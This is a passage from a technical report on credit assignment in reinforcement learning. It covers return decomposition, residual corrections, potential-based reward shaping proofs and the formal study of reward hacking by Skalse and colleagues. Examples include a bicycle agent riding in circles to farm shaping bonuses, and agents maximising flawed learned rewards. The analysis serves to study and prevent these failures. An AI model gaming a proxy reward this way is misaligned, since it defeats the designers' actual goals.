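Theorem 1 gives the gradient of the expected learned reward. If the learned rewards are wrong, this is the correct gradient of the wrong objective. Liu and colleagues correct for this with the residual, e = R − R̂. The true return is R̂ + e in every episode, so its gradient is the sum of the two gradients. The basic policy gradient holds for any score, including e, which gives

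∇J = ∇Ĵ + E[ e · Σₜ gₜ ]

The result is an unbiased estimate of the true return no matter how wrong the causal rewards are. RUDDER's extra reward at the end of the episode has the same effect if there is no discounting.

For example, suppose the reward model for the two actions learned r̂₀ = 0 and r̂₁ = −a₁. Both rewards are causal, but r̂₁ has the wrong sign, so on their own they give θ₁ a gradient of −1/4. The residual is a₁ − (−a₁) = 2a₁, which contributes E[2a₁(a₁ − 1/2)] = 1/2. The sum is 1/4, the true gradient.

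The corrected formula has a simpler form. Action aₜ receives the credit e + Qₜ. The residual contains every learned reward with a minus sign, so the rewards from step t onwards cancel, leaving

∇J = E[ Σₜ ( R − r̂₀ − r̂₁ − … − r̂ₜ₋₁ ) gₜ ]

Each action's credit is the true return minus the learned rewards for the steps before it. The learned rewards now act only as a baseline, and a causal baseline doesn't change the average gradient, as proved above.

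The correction can't repair a non-causal split. With r̂₀ = a₁ and r̂₁ = 0, the residual is zero, so the correction adds nothing. The simpler form also gives a₁ zero credit, since R − r̂₀ = a₁ − a₁ = 0. Weber, Heess and colleagues (2019), in *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs*, define a baseline for an action as any quantity whose product with the action's gradient term averages to zero. They show that any function of variables that the action doesn't influence qualifies. In the example, r̂₀ doesn't meet this condition because it is the action itself.

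The cancellation also limits how much the learned rewards can help. Suppose again that each of the robot's 1,000 steps adds independent scatter of one centimetre to the distance. Perfect step rewards remove the scatter of steps 0 to 399 from the credit for step 400, but the scatter of the other 600 steps remains, so the noise falls from about 32 centimetres to about 24. Averaged over all the steps, the variance of the credit halves at best. At the start of training, the learned rewards may be close to zero, which makes the formula nearly the same as the basic policy gradient.

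To reduce the noise further, Liu and colleagues estimate the two gradients separately, one from the learned rewards and one from the residual, and apply generalised advantage estimation to each. The discount and the critic can cut the noise from later steps, but the estimate is no longer exactly unbiased. Discounting can also weaken the correction, because the program adds the residual at the end of the episode, and in a long episode almost none of it reaches the early actions.

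Liu and colleagues tested the correction on Walker2D by training the agent with and without it. They varied how well the reward model fitted the returns by setting its learning rate to 0.01 or 0.001. Across five random seeds, learning was more robust with the correction, and they concluded that it is needed. Both versions worked reasonably well when the reward model fitted the returns closely, as expected from the formula, in which the correction shrinks with the residual. The evidence is limited to learning curves for one robot, and the learning rate controls the quality of the fit only indirectly.

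### Rewards fitted to the same episodes

The proofs treat r̂ as a fixed function, but Liu and colleagues fit the reward model to each new batch of episodes before they update the policy on that batch. The parameters φ therefore depend on every action in the batch. The reward for step 400 can still depend on the fall at step 900, because the fall shortened the walk and the fit adjusted φ to that shorter distance.

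In the extreme case, the model memorises the batch. If the robot's starting posture varies slightly between episodes, a flexible model can identify each stored episode from its first readings, assign the whole distance to step 0, and give every later step a reward of zero. Actions after the first then get no credit, even though the mask is intact and the residual is zero. This is the same non-causal split as in the two-action example, except that information about the future reaches the reward through φ.

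Baselines and critics have the same problem. When Schulman and colleagues use generalised advantage estimation, they update the policy before the critic, because a critic that overfits the batch could make every one-step surprise zero, and the estimated gradient with it. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) compared published code that fits a baseline to each batch before using it on that batch with versions that avoid the bias by fitting the baseline after the policy update. The biased method did best on a simulated humanoid, but biased methods were unstable on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. The bias doesn't always hurt, but it is hard to analyse because it depends on the size of the network and how long it trains.

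Complete memorisation is unlikely in the method of Liu and colleagues, because the buffer also contains older episodes and the fit is never exact. The program could remove the dependence altogether simply by updating the policy with the previous round's reward model before fitting the model to the new episodes. For those episodes, r̂ would then be a fixed function and the proofs would apply, although the rewards would be one round out of date.

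### A critic without memory

The critic is the other gap between proof and practice. The reward model of Liu and colleagues uses the whole history, but their critic, a small feed-forward network like the policy, sees only the current state. Two histories that end in the same state can lead to different future rewards, but the critic must predict the same value for both.

This is harmless when the forecast serves only as a baseline, but it causes problems when the forecast replaces observed rewards, as in generalised advantage estimation with λ below 1. In a modified version of the two-action example, the return is a₀·a₁, which is 1 only if both actions are 1, and the state after a₀ is the same whichever action the agent chose. The causal rewards r̂₀ = 0 and r̂₁ = a₀·a₁ are exact, and the true gradient for θ₀ is 1/8.

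The critic's forecast is 1/4 at the start and stays at 1/4 after a₀, since the critic can't tell which action the agent took. With λ = 0 and no discounting, the credit for a₀ is its reward plus the change in the forecast, 0 + 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, so the agent never learns that a₀ matters. For other values of λ, the gradient is λ/8, which is correct only at λ = 1.

The loss is greater over longer delays. If an action affects a reward 100 steps later and no state in between shows any trace of it, the credit is multiplied by λ¹⁰⁰. At λ = 0.95, that leaves about 0.6% of the proper amount.

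Weber and colleagues state a general condition under which a forecast can replace the observed later rewards. Once the forecast's inputs are known, those rewards must carry no further information about the action's gradient term. The current state and action together meet this condition, so a critic that learns the average observed reward-to-go for each state-action pair is valid even when rewards depend on history. The next state meets it only if it includes everything about the past that affects later rewards.

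Han, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards*, found a related error in tasks that pay one reward for each stretch of several steps. A critic that sees only the current state and action and learns from its own next forecast can settle on the wrong values, even with data from the current policy. They call this fixed point bias and give an example where it misleads the update of an already optimal policy. To fix it, they give the critic all the steps of the current stretch so far, and prove that it can then settle only on the correct values. The long input makes this critic harder to train, so they split it into a sum of two networks, one for the earlier steps and one for the current state and action.

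A better critic still leaves the policy without memory. Han and colleagues describe a task that starts in state A₀ or A₁ with equal probability. Both lead to state B, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and earns a reward of 1 if its choice differs from the starting state's subscript. An agent that sees only B earns the reward half the time, whatever it does, while one that remembers where it started can always earn it. Theorem 1 gives the correct gradient for the agent without memory, but that gradient is zero because no change to its policy at B can raise its expected reward.

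## Proofs: how the guarantees differ from hand-designed shaping

The residual correction stops learned step rewards from changing the task. Designers who write extra rewards by hand faced the same risk much earlier, and their main safeguard is to restrict the form of those rewards. Without discounting, the two safeguards are closely related.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward for riding towards the goal and received no penalty for riding away from it. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. The bicycle moved closer to the goal during about half of each lap, so the agent earned a reward on every lap.

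Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, on a 1999 paper of the same name, illustrate the problem with a simple numerical example. A bicycle moves along a line of four states. Each move between neighbouring states gives a reward of −1, and the move from the last state to the goal gives 100. Riding straight to the goal from the farthest state earns −3 + 100 = 97.

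Now a designer adds a bonus of 3 for every forward move along the line. A forward move earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a backward move still earns −1, so going forward and back earns +1. Riding straight to the finish earns 106, but an agent that first goes back and forth 1,000 times earns 1,106. With no time limit, the agent can always earn more by delaying the finish.

The remedy is to make the penalty for a backward move equal to the bonus for a forward move. The four states get the values 0, 3, 6 and 9, the goal also gets 9, and the bonus for each move is the change in value. A forward move still earns 2, but a backward move now earns −1 − 3 = −4. The loop therefore earns −2, as it did before shaping, and the straight ride still earns 106.

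### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this remedy works in general, and traced several well-known shaping failures to bonuses of other forms. Let the potential Φ be any function of the state. For a move from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding F to the task's own reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potential and whatever the environment's physics.

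Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give a short proof. Over n steps, the discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential except the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. In an endless task with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the last term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), shrinks to zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount. Jenner and colleagues compare this with a hill, where the energy needed to get from one point to another depends on the two points, not the path.

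The same sum can start from any later state. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Shaping lowers it by Φ(s):

Q_shaped(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

All actions in s lose the same amount, so the best one stays the best. Klassen points out that this identity holds for every policy. A policy that is nearly optimal in the shaped task is therefore nearly optimal in the original one.

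Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the theorem doesn't stop the agent from collecting positive shaping rewards in a loop. Suppose the potential at the start is −10, γ is 0.99 and the agent never moves. Each step gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1. Over an endless episode, the discounted total is 10, which equals −Φ(s₀). Every other policy also collects this total, so standing still gives no advantage.

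### The converse

The theorem also has a converse. If an added reward is not the discounted change in some potential, it changes the optimal policy in at least one task, because its totals differ along two trajectories from the same start. Suppose the shaping rewards total 1 more along the first trajectory than along the second. If the second trajectory's return in the real task is 0.5 higher, the shaped agent will prefer the worse trajectory.

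This argument works only if the agent can choose between the trajectories. Jenner and colleagues make this precise by requiring that whenever a state can lead to two different next states, different actions can lead to them. Under this condition, potential-based shaping is the only safe added reward, even if the designer knows that certain moves are impossible. In a maze, for example, knowing that the agent cannot jump through walls does not make other bonuses safe for every task.

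Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular task. The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* qualifies the converse with the words "unless further assumptions are made", and Bahrpeyma warns against reading the converse as a ban on every other form. For example, a bonus of 0.01 for riding towards the goal would not have made loops worthwhile in Klassen's example, because each move carries a penalty of 1. But the designer has to check this for each task, which is unnecessary with a potential.

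### What happens at the end of an episode

When an episode ends after n steps, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains, and the agent can influence it. Suppose the walking robot's potential is ten times the height of its torso in metres, with no discount. The robot gets 12 from this term if it finishes standing at 1.2 metres, but only 2 if it finishes lying at 0.2 metres. The agent would give up to ten metres of walking distance to finish standing.

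The standard solution is to set the potential to zero at the end of every episode, whether the robot has fallen or run out of time. The shaping reward on the last step then cancels whatever the robot had gained for height. Bahrpeyma points out that a learned potential will not automatically meet this condition, so the programmer has to impose it. The goal in the bicycle example had a potential of 9, but this causes no problem because the goal is the only end state and there is no discount. Subtracting 9 from all five potentials makes the goal's potential zero without changing any shaping reward.

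Whether a constant bonus is safe also depends on how the episode ends. In an endless discounted task, a bonus of c per step is the shaping reward for a potential of −c/(1−γ) in every state, so it doesn't change which policy is best. In the published version of Walker2D, however, a fall ends the episode, and the robot stops receiving the bonus for staying upright. The bonus therefore rewards long episodes, and a cautious robot may collect more reward than a fast one. This is one reason the running example leaves it out.

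### A potential is a first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed what shaping does to a simple learner. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each move from s to s′ with reward r, it adds a fraction α of the following error to the entry for s and a:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Take one learner whose table starts at zero and who receives shaping rewards. Give a second learner no shaping rewards, but start each entry of its table at Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, the second table always equals the first plus Φ(s). To see why, suppose this is true before some update. The error of the second learner is then

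r + γ max( Q(s′,a′) + Φ(s′) ) − Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = r + F(s,s′) + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

The right side is the error of the shaped learner, so both tables change by the same amount and the difference between them remains Φ(s). Most rules for choosing actions use only the differences between Q-values in the same state, so the two learners behave identically under those rules.

A potential is therefore the designer's guess, before training, of each state's value. The ideal guess is V*, the value of each state under an optimal policy. With Φ = V*, every state in the shaped task has an optimal value of zero, so the learner no longer has to estimate future rewards. Klassen describes one of Ng and colleagues' approximations for a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and an attempted move succeeds 80% of the time. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly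 minus the number of steps needed.

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) use the example of a pole balanced on a cart, where the only penalty is for a crash. Until updates spread that penalty back through the table of values, all the other states look the same to the agent. A potential that falls as the pole tips gives the agent early information that tipping is bad.

According to Wiewiora, an agent whose initial Q-values are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions just to find the goal. If the initial values are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time is only polynomial, because each result that falls short of the agent's estimate leads it to try something new. The shaping theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same in both cases, but it doesn't bound how long the agent takes to learn that policy.

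For policy gradients, a potential acts as a baseline. With no discount and a potential of zero at the end of the episode, the shaping rewards from step t onwards add up to −Φ(sₜ). The action aₜ cannot affect this amount, so adding it to the reward-to-go leaves the expected gradient unchanged and affects only the gradient's noise. A good potential acts like a critic that is useful from the start of training.

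The equivalence for tabular learning does not carry over directly to neural networks. Bahrpeyma describes a 2025 experiment in which adding a constant to the potential measurably changed how well deep reinforcement learning worked, although in theory such a shift should make no difference.

### Potentials that change during training

Newer methods let the potential improve as the agent learns. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* is an example: *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) takes the potential from the agent's own value estimates. The telescoping proof still works if each state's potential has the same value when the agent arrives as when it leaves:

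F = γΦ_new(s′) − Φ_old(s)

Here Φ_new is the potential in use when the agent arrives at s′, and it becomes Φ_old for the next step. The intermediate terms then cancel as before. Bahrpeyma warns that stored experience can break this pairing. If a program keeps the old Φ(s) but recomputes Φ(s′) with a later version of the potential, the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both terms restores the correct form, but the agent's rewards then change every time the potential is revised.

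*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies bonuses for exploring unfamiliar states, which can distract the agent from the task. An earlier method, potential-based intrinsic motivation, adds the bonuses during the episode and subtracts them all at the last step. Because later rewards are discounted, it has to subtract more than it added. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first of 1,000 steps requires subtracting about 23,000 at the last.

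On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are very rare, Forbes and colleagues found that this method and two others with similar guarantees did no better than the plain exploration bonus. Their own method, ADOPS, did better than the plain bonus. It adjusts the bonus only when the bonus would change which actions are best, which it judges from two sets of critic estimates, one for the game's score and one for the bonus. The total bonus can then depend on the agent's actions, which potential-based shaping doesn't allow. This is consistent with the converse because ADOPS adapts to the task at hand, but its protection depends on how good the critics' estimates are.

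### Redistribution with an unchanged total

The shaping theorem doesn't directly apply to return decomposition. Bahrpeyma distinguishes methods that add to the task's reward from those that replace it and those that redistribute it. The theorem covers only the first kind, so the others need their own proofs.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues supplied one for redistribution. They define two tasks as strictly return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every trajectory has the same expected total in both. Such tasks have the same optimal policies. The proof takes one line, because the probability of a trajectory depends on the policy and the physics but not on the rewards:

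J(π) = Σ_τ P(τ|π) · R(τ)

Neither factor changes, so every policy keeps its expected return. The whole ranking of policies therefore stays the same, not just which policy is best.

The theorem also holds for the split in the two-action example that left reward-to-go with no gradient, so it guarantees less than it may appear to. Arjona-Medina and colleagues caution that it doesn't ensure a learner finds the optimal policy, because training can settle on a worse one.

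Potential-based shaping can be treated as a special case of redistribution if the potential is zero at the start and at the end, because the shaping rewards then add up to zero and the total return doesn't change. A designer can always arrange this by adding an artificial state before the first state and another after the last.

### Rewards that leave nothing to expect

Some redistributions are much better for learning than others. Arjona-Medina and colleagues define a redistribution as optimal if, after every step, the expected sum of all later rewards is zero. The immediate reward is then enough to judge whether an action was good.

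Write qₜ for the Q-value at step t in the original task, where the only reward is the final score. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that, when each reward depends only on the current and previous steps, the redistribution is optimal exactly when the expected rewards are

r̂ₜ = qₜ − qₜ₋₁

No reward arrives between steps t and t + 1, so qₜ is the average of qₜ₊₁ over everything that can happen next. The difference qₜ₊₁ − qₜ therefore averages zero, as does every later difference.

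With these rewards, an action's average immediate reward is its original Q-value minus a number that depends only on the state, so the agent can compare the actions in a state by their average immediate rewards. In Go, if a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, the reward for a move is the change in the probability of winning. A move that raises this probability from 50% to 60% gets a reward of 0.1, even if the agent loses 100 moves later.

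These rewards are optimal for one policy only, so they have to change as the agent improves. The theorem also assumes that the state contains everything that matters for the final score. The robot's 17 readings don't include its position, so forecasts of its final score have to use the whole history. Even with complete states, the reward at step t depends on the previous state and action as well as the current ones, which is a problem for a critic without memory.

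### The compensation that restores the total

RUDDER replaces the unknown Q-values with the LSTM's forecasts gₜ. These are never perfect, so RUDDER's extra reward at the end makes up the gap between the last forecast, g_T, and the true score R:

compensation = R − g_T

The gap may come from a bad forecast or from randomness in the score itself. If identical episodes can receive different scores, even a perfect network can only predict the average score. Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that the program cannot distinguish these causes early in training, but it doesn't need to, because the compensation makes the total equal to R either way.

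In some experiments, the compensation is spread equally over all the steps. The totals still match, so the optimal policies are the same, but the rewards are no longer causal.

### The link between the two guarantees

With no discount, RUDDER's rewards are exactly the single final score plus potential-based shaping. The potential is a function of the history rather than of the current state alone. Before the agent chooses action aₜ, let the potential be the latest forecast:

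Φₜ = gₜ₋₁, with Φ₀ = 0 at the start and Φ = 0 after the last step

For every step before the last, the original reward is zero and the shaping reward is

Φₜ₊₁ − Φₜ = gₜ − gₜ₋₁

which is RUDDER's reward. At the last step, the original reward is R and the potential drops from g_T₋₁ to zero. The agent receives

R − g_T₋₁ = (g_T − g_T₋₁) + (R − g_T)

The first bracket is RUDDER's last forecast difference and the second is the compensation. The telescoping proof works for histories as well as states because it makes no assumption about what the potential depends on. Bahrpeyma reviews other recent work that uses potentials over histories.

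The shaping theorem holds for any potential, so the forecasts can be completely wrong without changing the optimal policy. In the small example from earlier, A followed by B returns 3 and A followed by C returns 1. Suppose an untrained network forecasts 10 after A, 0 after B and 5 after C:

| Episode | Reward for A | Reward for B or C | Compensation | Total | Total without compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
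| A, then B | 10 | −10 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A, then C | 10 | −5 | −4 | 1 | 5 |

With the compensation, B is still the better choice by 2. Without it, the agent will learn to choose C.

In general, an agent without the compensation collects g_T, so it maximises the network's last forecast instead of the true score. Errors in the earlier forecasts still cancel, but an error in the last one becomes part of the objective, so any policy that leads to an ending the network overestimates is credited with the excess.

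The link extends to the Transformer of Liu and colleagues. If each step reward is causal, meaning it depends only on the history so far, the running total of the rewards can serve as the potential, because each reward is the change in that total. Adding the residual at the end makes the learned rewards equivalent to the original score plus shaping. If the rewards use later steps, the running total at step t isn't known at step t, so it isn't a potential over histories. In that case, the return-equivalence theorem still applies, but the results about Q-values and baselines don't.

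Look-back advice, which long predates RUDDER, rewards the agent with Φ(sₜ,aₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁)/γ, where the potential Φ depends on the action as well as the state. With γ = 1, this is the same kind of difference as in the optimal redistribution. Look-ahead advice instead gives γΦ(sₜ₊₁,aₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ,aₜ). Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that this reward is non-causal, because it depends on an action the agent hasn't chosen yet. Look-ahead advice also lowers the Q-values of different actions by different amounts, so the agent has to add Φ(s,a) back before comparing them.

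### Why a discount breaks the guarantee

Arjona-Medina and colleagues assume γ = 1. With a smaller γ, each forecast enters the discounted total once as γᵗgₜ and once as −γᵗ⁺¹gₜ, so the two no longer cancel. If the compensation arrives with the last step's reward, the agent's discounted total is

γᵀR + (1 − γ) · ( g₀ + γg₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹g_T₋₁ )

The extra term pays the agent for reaching histories with high forecasts, whether or not the forecasts are right.

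Suppose only the first choice matters in a two-step episode, where X returns 1 and Y returns 2. The discount is 0.9, and the network wrongly forecasts a return of 20 after X and 0 after Y. X is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9, while Y is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The agent therefore prefers X, even though it receives the full compensation for the forecast error.

Using γgₜ − gₜ₋₁ as the reward for each step before the last, and R − g_T₋₁ for the last, would restore the cancellation. The agent's discounted total would be γᵀR, the same as with the single score alone. But discounting shrinks that score more the later it arrives. At γ = 0.99, a walk of five metres that ends in a fall after 500 steps is worth about 0.03, and one of six metres over 1,000 steps is worth about 0.0003. The new step rewards would therefore still favour the shorter walk, as the discounted single score does.

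Liu and colleagues used γ = 0.99 in tasks with a single final score, so the guarantee for the undiscounted case doesn't cover their experiments, even if the residual is exact. A discount may still be worth using because it reduces noise, but its effect on the objective then has to be tested by experiment.

### Why shaping can still be slow

Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that even with potential-based shaping, the number of updates that temporal-difference methods such as Q-learning need can grow exponentially with the reward's delay. These methods update each estimate from the next one. Shaping keeps the original reward at the end of the episode, so the learner still has to carry it back to the actions that earned it.

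The length of this delay depends on the learning rate. Suppose an agent follows a fixed path of 20 steps to a reward. In each episode, the reward's effect on the value estimates moves back by only one step. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for the first step reaches half the reward after about 200 episodes. If the learning rate for the nth update is 1/n, so that each estimate is a plain average of its targets, reaching half the reward takes hundreds of millions of episodes. Policy gradients that use the full reward-to-go avoid this delay because the score reaches every action immediately, but noise in the score also affects their updates.

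Wiewiora's result shows that a potential changes the learner's initial value estimates, so the learner has to carry back only the potential's error. A perfect potential would leave nothing to carry back, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that shaping with the exact value function would also bring the expected future return to zero. Their objection therefore applies to the potentials that designers can write in practice, not to shaping in general.

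That limitation is serious for the walking robot, because a potential based on the 17 readings, which don't include position, cannot cancel the final distance. RUDDER's forecast can draw on the whole episode so far. When the forecast is good, the last reward, R − g_T, is close to zero, so there is little left to pass back to earlier steps. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also tested the difference in speed on a small grid, which this report covers with the simulated control experiments.

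The return-equivalence theorem guarantees that RUDDER preserves the optimal policies only if the compensation is included. Many return decomposition methods leave it out and train the agent on the learned rewards alone. The table compares potential-based shaping with return decomposition, with and without the compensation.

| | Potential-based shaping by hand | Return decomposition |
|---|---|---|
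| Who supplies the knowledge | A designer, who writes Φ before training | A model, which learns from finished episodes and their scores |
| Added or substituted reward | Added to the task's own reward | Substituted for the final score; with the compensation and no discount, equivalent to an added reward |
| Effect of an error | Slower learning, but the same optimal policy if Φ is zero at the end | The same optimal policy with the compensation and no discount; otherwise possibly a different one |
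| Data needed | None beyond the agent's own training | Many scored episodes, with enough variety to separate good steps from bad |
| Typical failure | The potential says little about the distant outcome, or the designer uses a bonus that isn't potential-based and the agent rides in circles | The model gives credit to the wrong steps, and the agent pursues the error |

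## Proofs: what an inaccurate learned reward can do to the policy

An agent that trains only on the learned rewards learns to maximize them even where they are wrong. How much this harms the policy depends on the kind of error and on whether the agent's later episodes reveal it.

### Three gaps between the goal and the credit

A specification error is a mismatch between what the designer wants and what the return measures. The designer of the walking robot wants a steady gait, but the simulator reports distance, so a robot that throws itself forward may outscore one that walks. Language models have the same problem when the score depends only on the final answer. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) points out that a chain of reasoning can contain mistakes and still end in the right answer.

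The residual is the difference between the measured return and the sum of the learned rewards. It can be zero even when the wrong steps get the rewards, so misplaced credit is a separate problem. The table shows what each safeguard from the earlier sections does.

| Gap | Example | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification error: the designer's aim and the measured return | A robot scores well by lunging instead of walking | A better score; no change to the reward model helps |
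| Residual: the measured return and the learned sum | The model predicts 5 for an episode that scores 0 | The residual correction or RUDDER's compensation, once the environment has scored the episode |
| Misplaced credit: the learned sum and the reward for each step | The first step gets the reward that the second step earned | Causal rewards keep the gradient correct; return equivalence preserves only the optimal policies |

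The residual correction and the return-equivalence theorem both take the measured return as given, so an agent with a perfect correction optimises it exactly, including any flaws in it.

### Exact fits that disagree

Suppose that in every stored episode the agent takes action A and then action B, and the return is 1. Any two rewards that add up to 1 fit these episodes with zero regression loss, for example (1, 0), (0, 1) or (5, −4), where the first number is the reward for A. More episodes of the same kind would not help to choose between these pairs.

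Now suppose the agent takes A and then skips B, which it never did in the stored episodes. Suppose also that the reward model outputs 0 for skipping B and that the episode's true return is 0.

| Learned rewards for A and B | Learned return, A then B | Learned return, A then skip | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | To take B |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | No preference |
| 5 and −4 | 1 | 5 | To skip B |

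With the rewards 5 and −4, the learned return rises from 1 to 5 as the agent learns to skip B, while the true return falls from 1 to 0.

If the rewards are stored in a table and start at zero, gradient descent moves both equally and stops at ½ and ½. A neural network can end up far from this because it computes similar rewards for similar steps. If A resembles a step worth 5 in other episodes, the network may give A about 5 and B about −4 so that they sum to 1.

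The variance penalty of Ren and colleagues would also favour ½ and ½, so the agent would keep taking B. But if the true rewards were 5 and −4, the agent should skip B, and the smooth fit would discourage it from skipping B.

The residual correction works as soon as the agent has skipped B once and the environment has scored the episode. For that episode, the residual is 0 − 5 = −5, so skipping gets a credit of −5 + 0 = −5. After A and B, the residual is zero and B gets a credit of −4. B's credit is now higher by 1, which is the true difference, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

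Refitting the model on the new episode changes the rewards themselves. The fit now has to satisfy two equations:

r̂(A) + r̂(B) = 1

r̂(A) + r̂(skip) = 0

Every exact fit therefore has r̂(B) − r̂(skip) = 1. If a table starts with rewards of 5 for A, −4 for B and 0 for skipping, gradient descent changes them to 10/3, −7/3 and −10/3. The agent then takes B, because its learned reward is higher than the one for skipping.

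The repair may be slow. If only one stored episode in 100 skips B, plain gradient descent removes the new error about 130 times more slowly than an error in the common episodes. The repair speeds up as the agent skips B more often, because the buffer then contains more such episodes.

The old episodes have to stay in the buffer too. Suppose the program keeps only recent episodes, and all of them skip B. Gradient descent then ends with learned rewards of 2.5 for A and −2.5 for skipping, and the reward for B stays at −4. The loss is zero again, but the learned reward for skipping is still 1.5 higher than for B. The agent can recover only if its policy is random enough to try B again.

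A frozen reward model is never fitted to the second equation. The agent continues to receive a learned reward of 5 for an episode whose actual score is 0, and checking the model against the original episodes still shows a perfect fit.

### What unlimited data would leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study how much about a reward function remains unknown even with unlimited data. They call a reward partially identifiable if several reward functions fit the data equally well. One of their theorems covers a learner that knows the exact return of every trajectory the agent could produce. In a finite environment, this determines the reward function except for two kinds of change:

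- Rewards for moves that the agent can never reach may take any value.
- The learned reward may include potential-based shaping, if the potential is zero in every starting state and every end state.

Neither kind changes which policies are optimal. With complete data, then, different exact fits are harmless.

The A and B example fits this theorem closely, because the rewards 5 and −4 are the rewards 0 and 1 plus shaping with a potential of 5 in the state after A. The agent gains 5 on entering that state and, for the shaping to be harmless, must lose 5 however it leaves, including by skipping B. No stored episode included skipping B after A, so the model learned no penalty for it.

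The theorem also assumes that the reward learner and the agent use the same discount. Liu and colleagues discount the agent's rewards but not the sum of learned rewards. Leftover shaping can therefore change which policy is optimal for their agent, as RUDDER's forecasts can when rewards are discounted.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let J₁ be a policy's expected return under the true reward and J₂ its expected return under the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

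J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. In the A and B example, an agent that takes B with probability p has a true return of p and a learned return of 5 − 4p, so any change in p that raises one lowers the other.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if each policy cleans a fixed set of rooms. It may give two sets the same score when their true rewards differ, but it never ranks the set with the lower true reward higher.

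That safety disappears once the policy can be random. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets 1 from the true reward and 0 from the proxy. A robot that cleans only the attic, half the time, averages 0.5 on both. The second robot scores higher on the proxy, although it cleans less.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite environment. If all random policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. They give a short argument for policies with memory. Suppose two rewards never disagree, so they share a best policy and a worst policy. A third policy can make one random draw at the start of the episode, then follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Its expected return under both rewards rises linearly with λ.

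Any other policy π matches this mixture at some λ = α under the first reward and at some λ = β under the second. If α is smaller than β, a mixture with λ between them beats π under the first reward and loses to it under the second, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works if α is larger. So α = β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

The full theorem also covers policies without memory. It still holds if the agent considers only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones. But for a finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

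Almost any error in a learned reward, however small, therefore makes the proxy hackable. But the definition doesn't measure the damage. A policy that loses a millimetre of walking distance makes the proxy hackable just as one that loses five metres does, even if training would never find that policy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy doesn't guarantee hacking. They advise using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, and validating the policy itself before deploying it.

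*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a more practical threshold. It counts a result as hacking only if the trained policy's true return is lower than that of a base policy. It also requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under the base policy. If the base policy always takes A and then B, with true rewards of 0 and 1, skipping B lowers the true return from 1 to 0 and so meets the first condition. But the learned rewards for these steps, 5 and −4, are perfectly negatively correlated with the true rewards. A reward model can therefore fit every return exactly and still fail the correlation requirement for a reasonable proxy.

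*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the weaker definition for one of its guarantees. It proves that optimising its repaired reward never gives the agent a lower true return than the reference policy.

### Low training error and high regret

A policy's regret is the difference between its expected return and that of the best policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model with a low average error can still produce a policy with high regret. This happens because training changes the policy, and the new policy produces episodes that were rare in the data, a problem called distribution shift.

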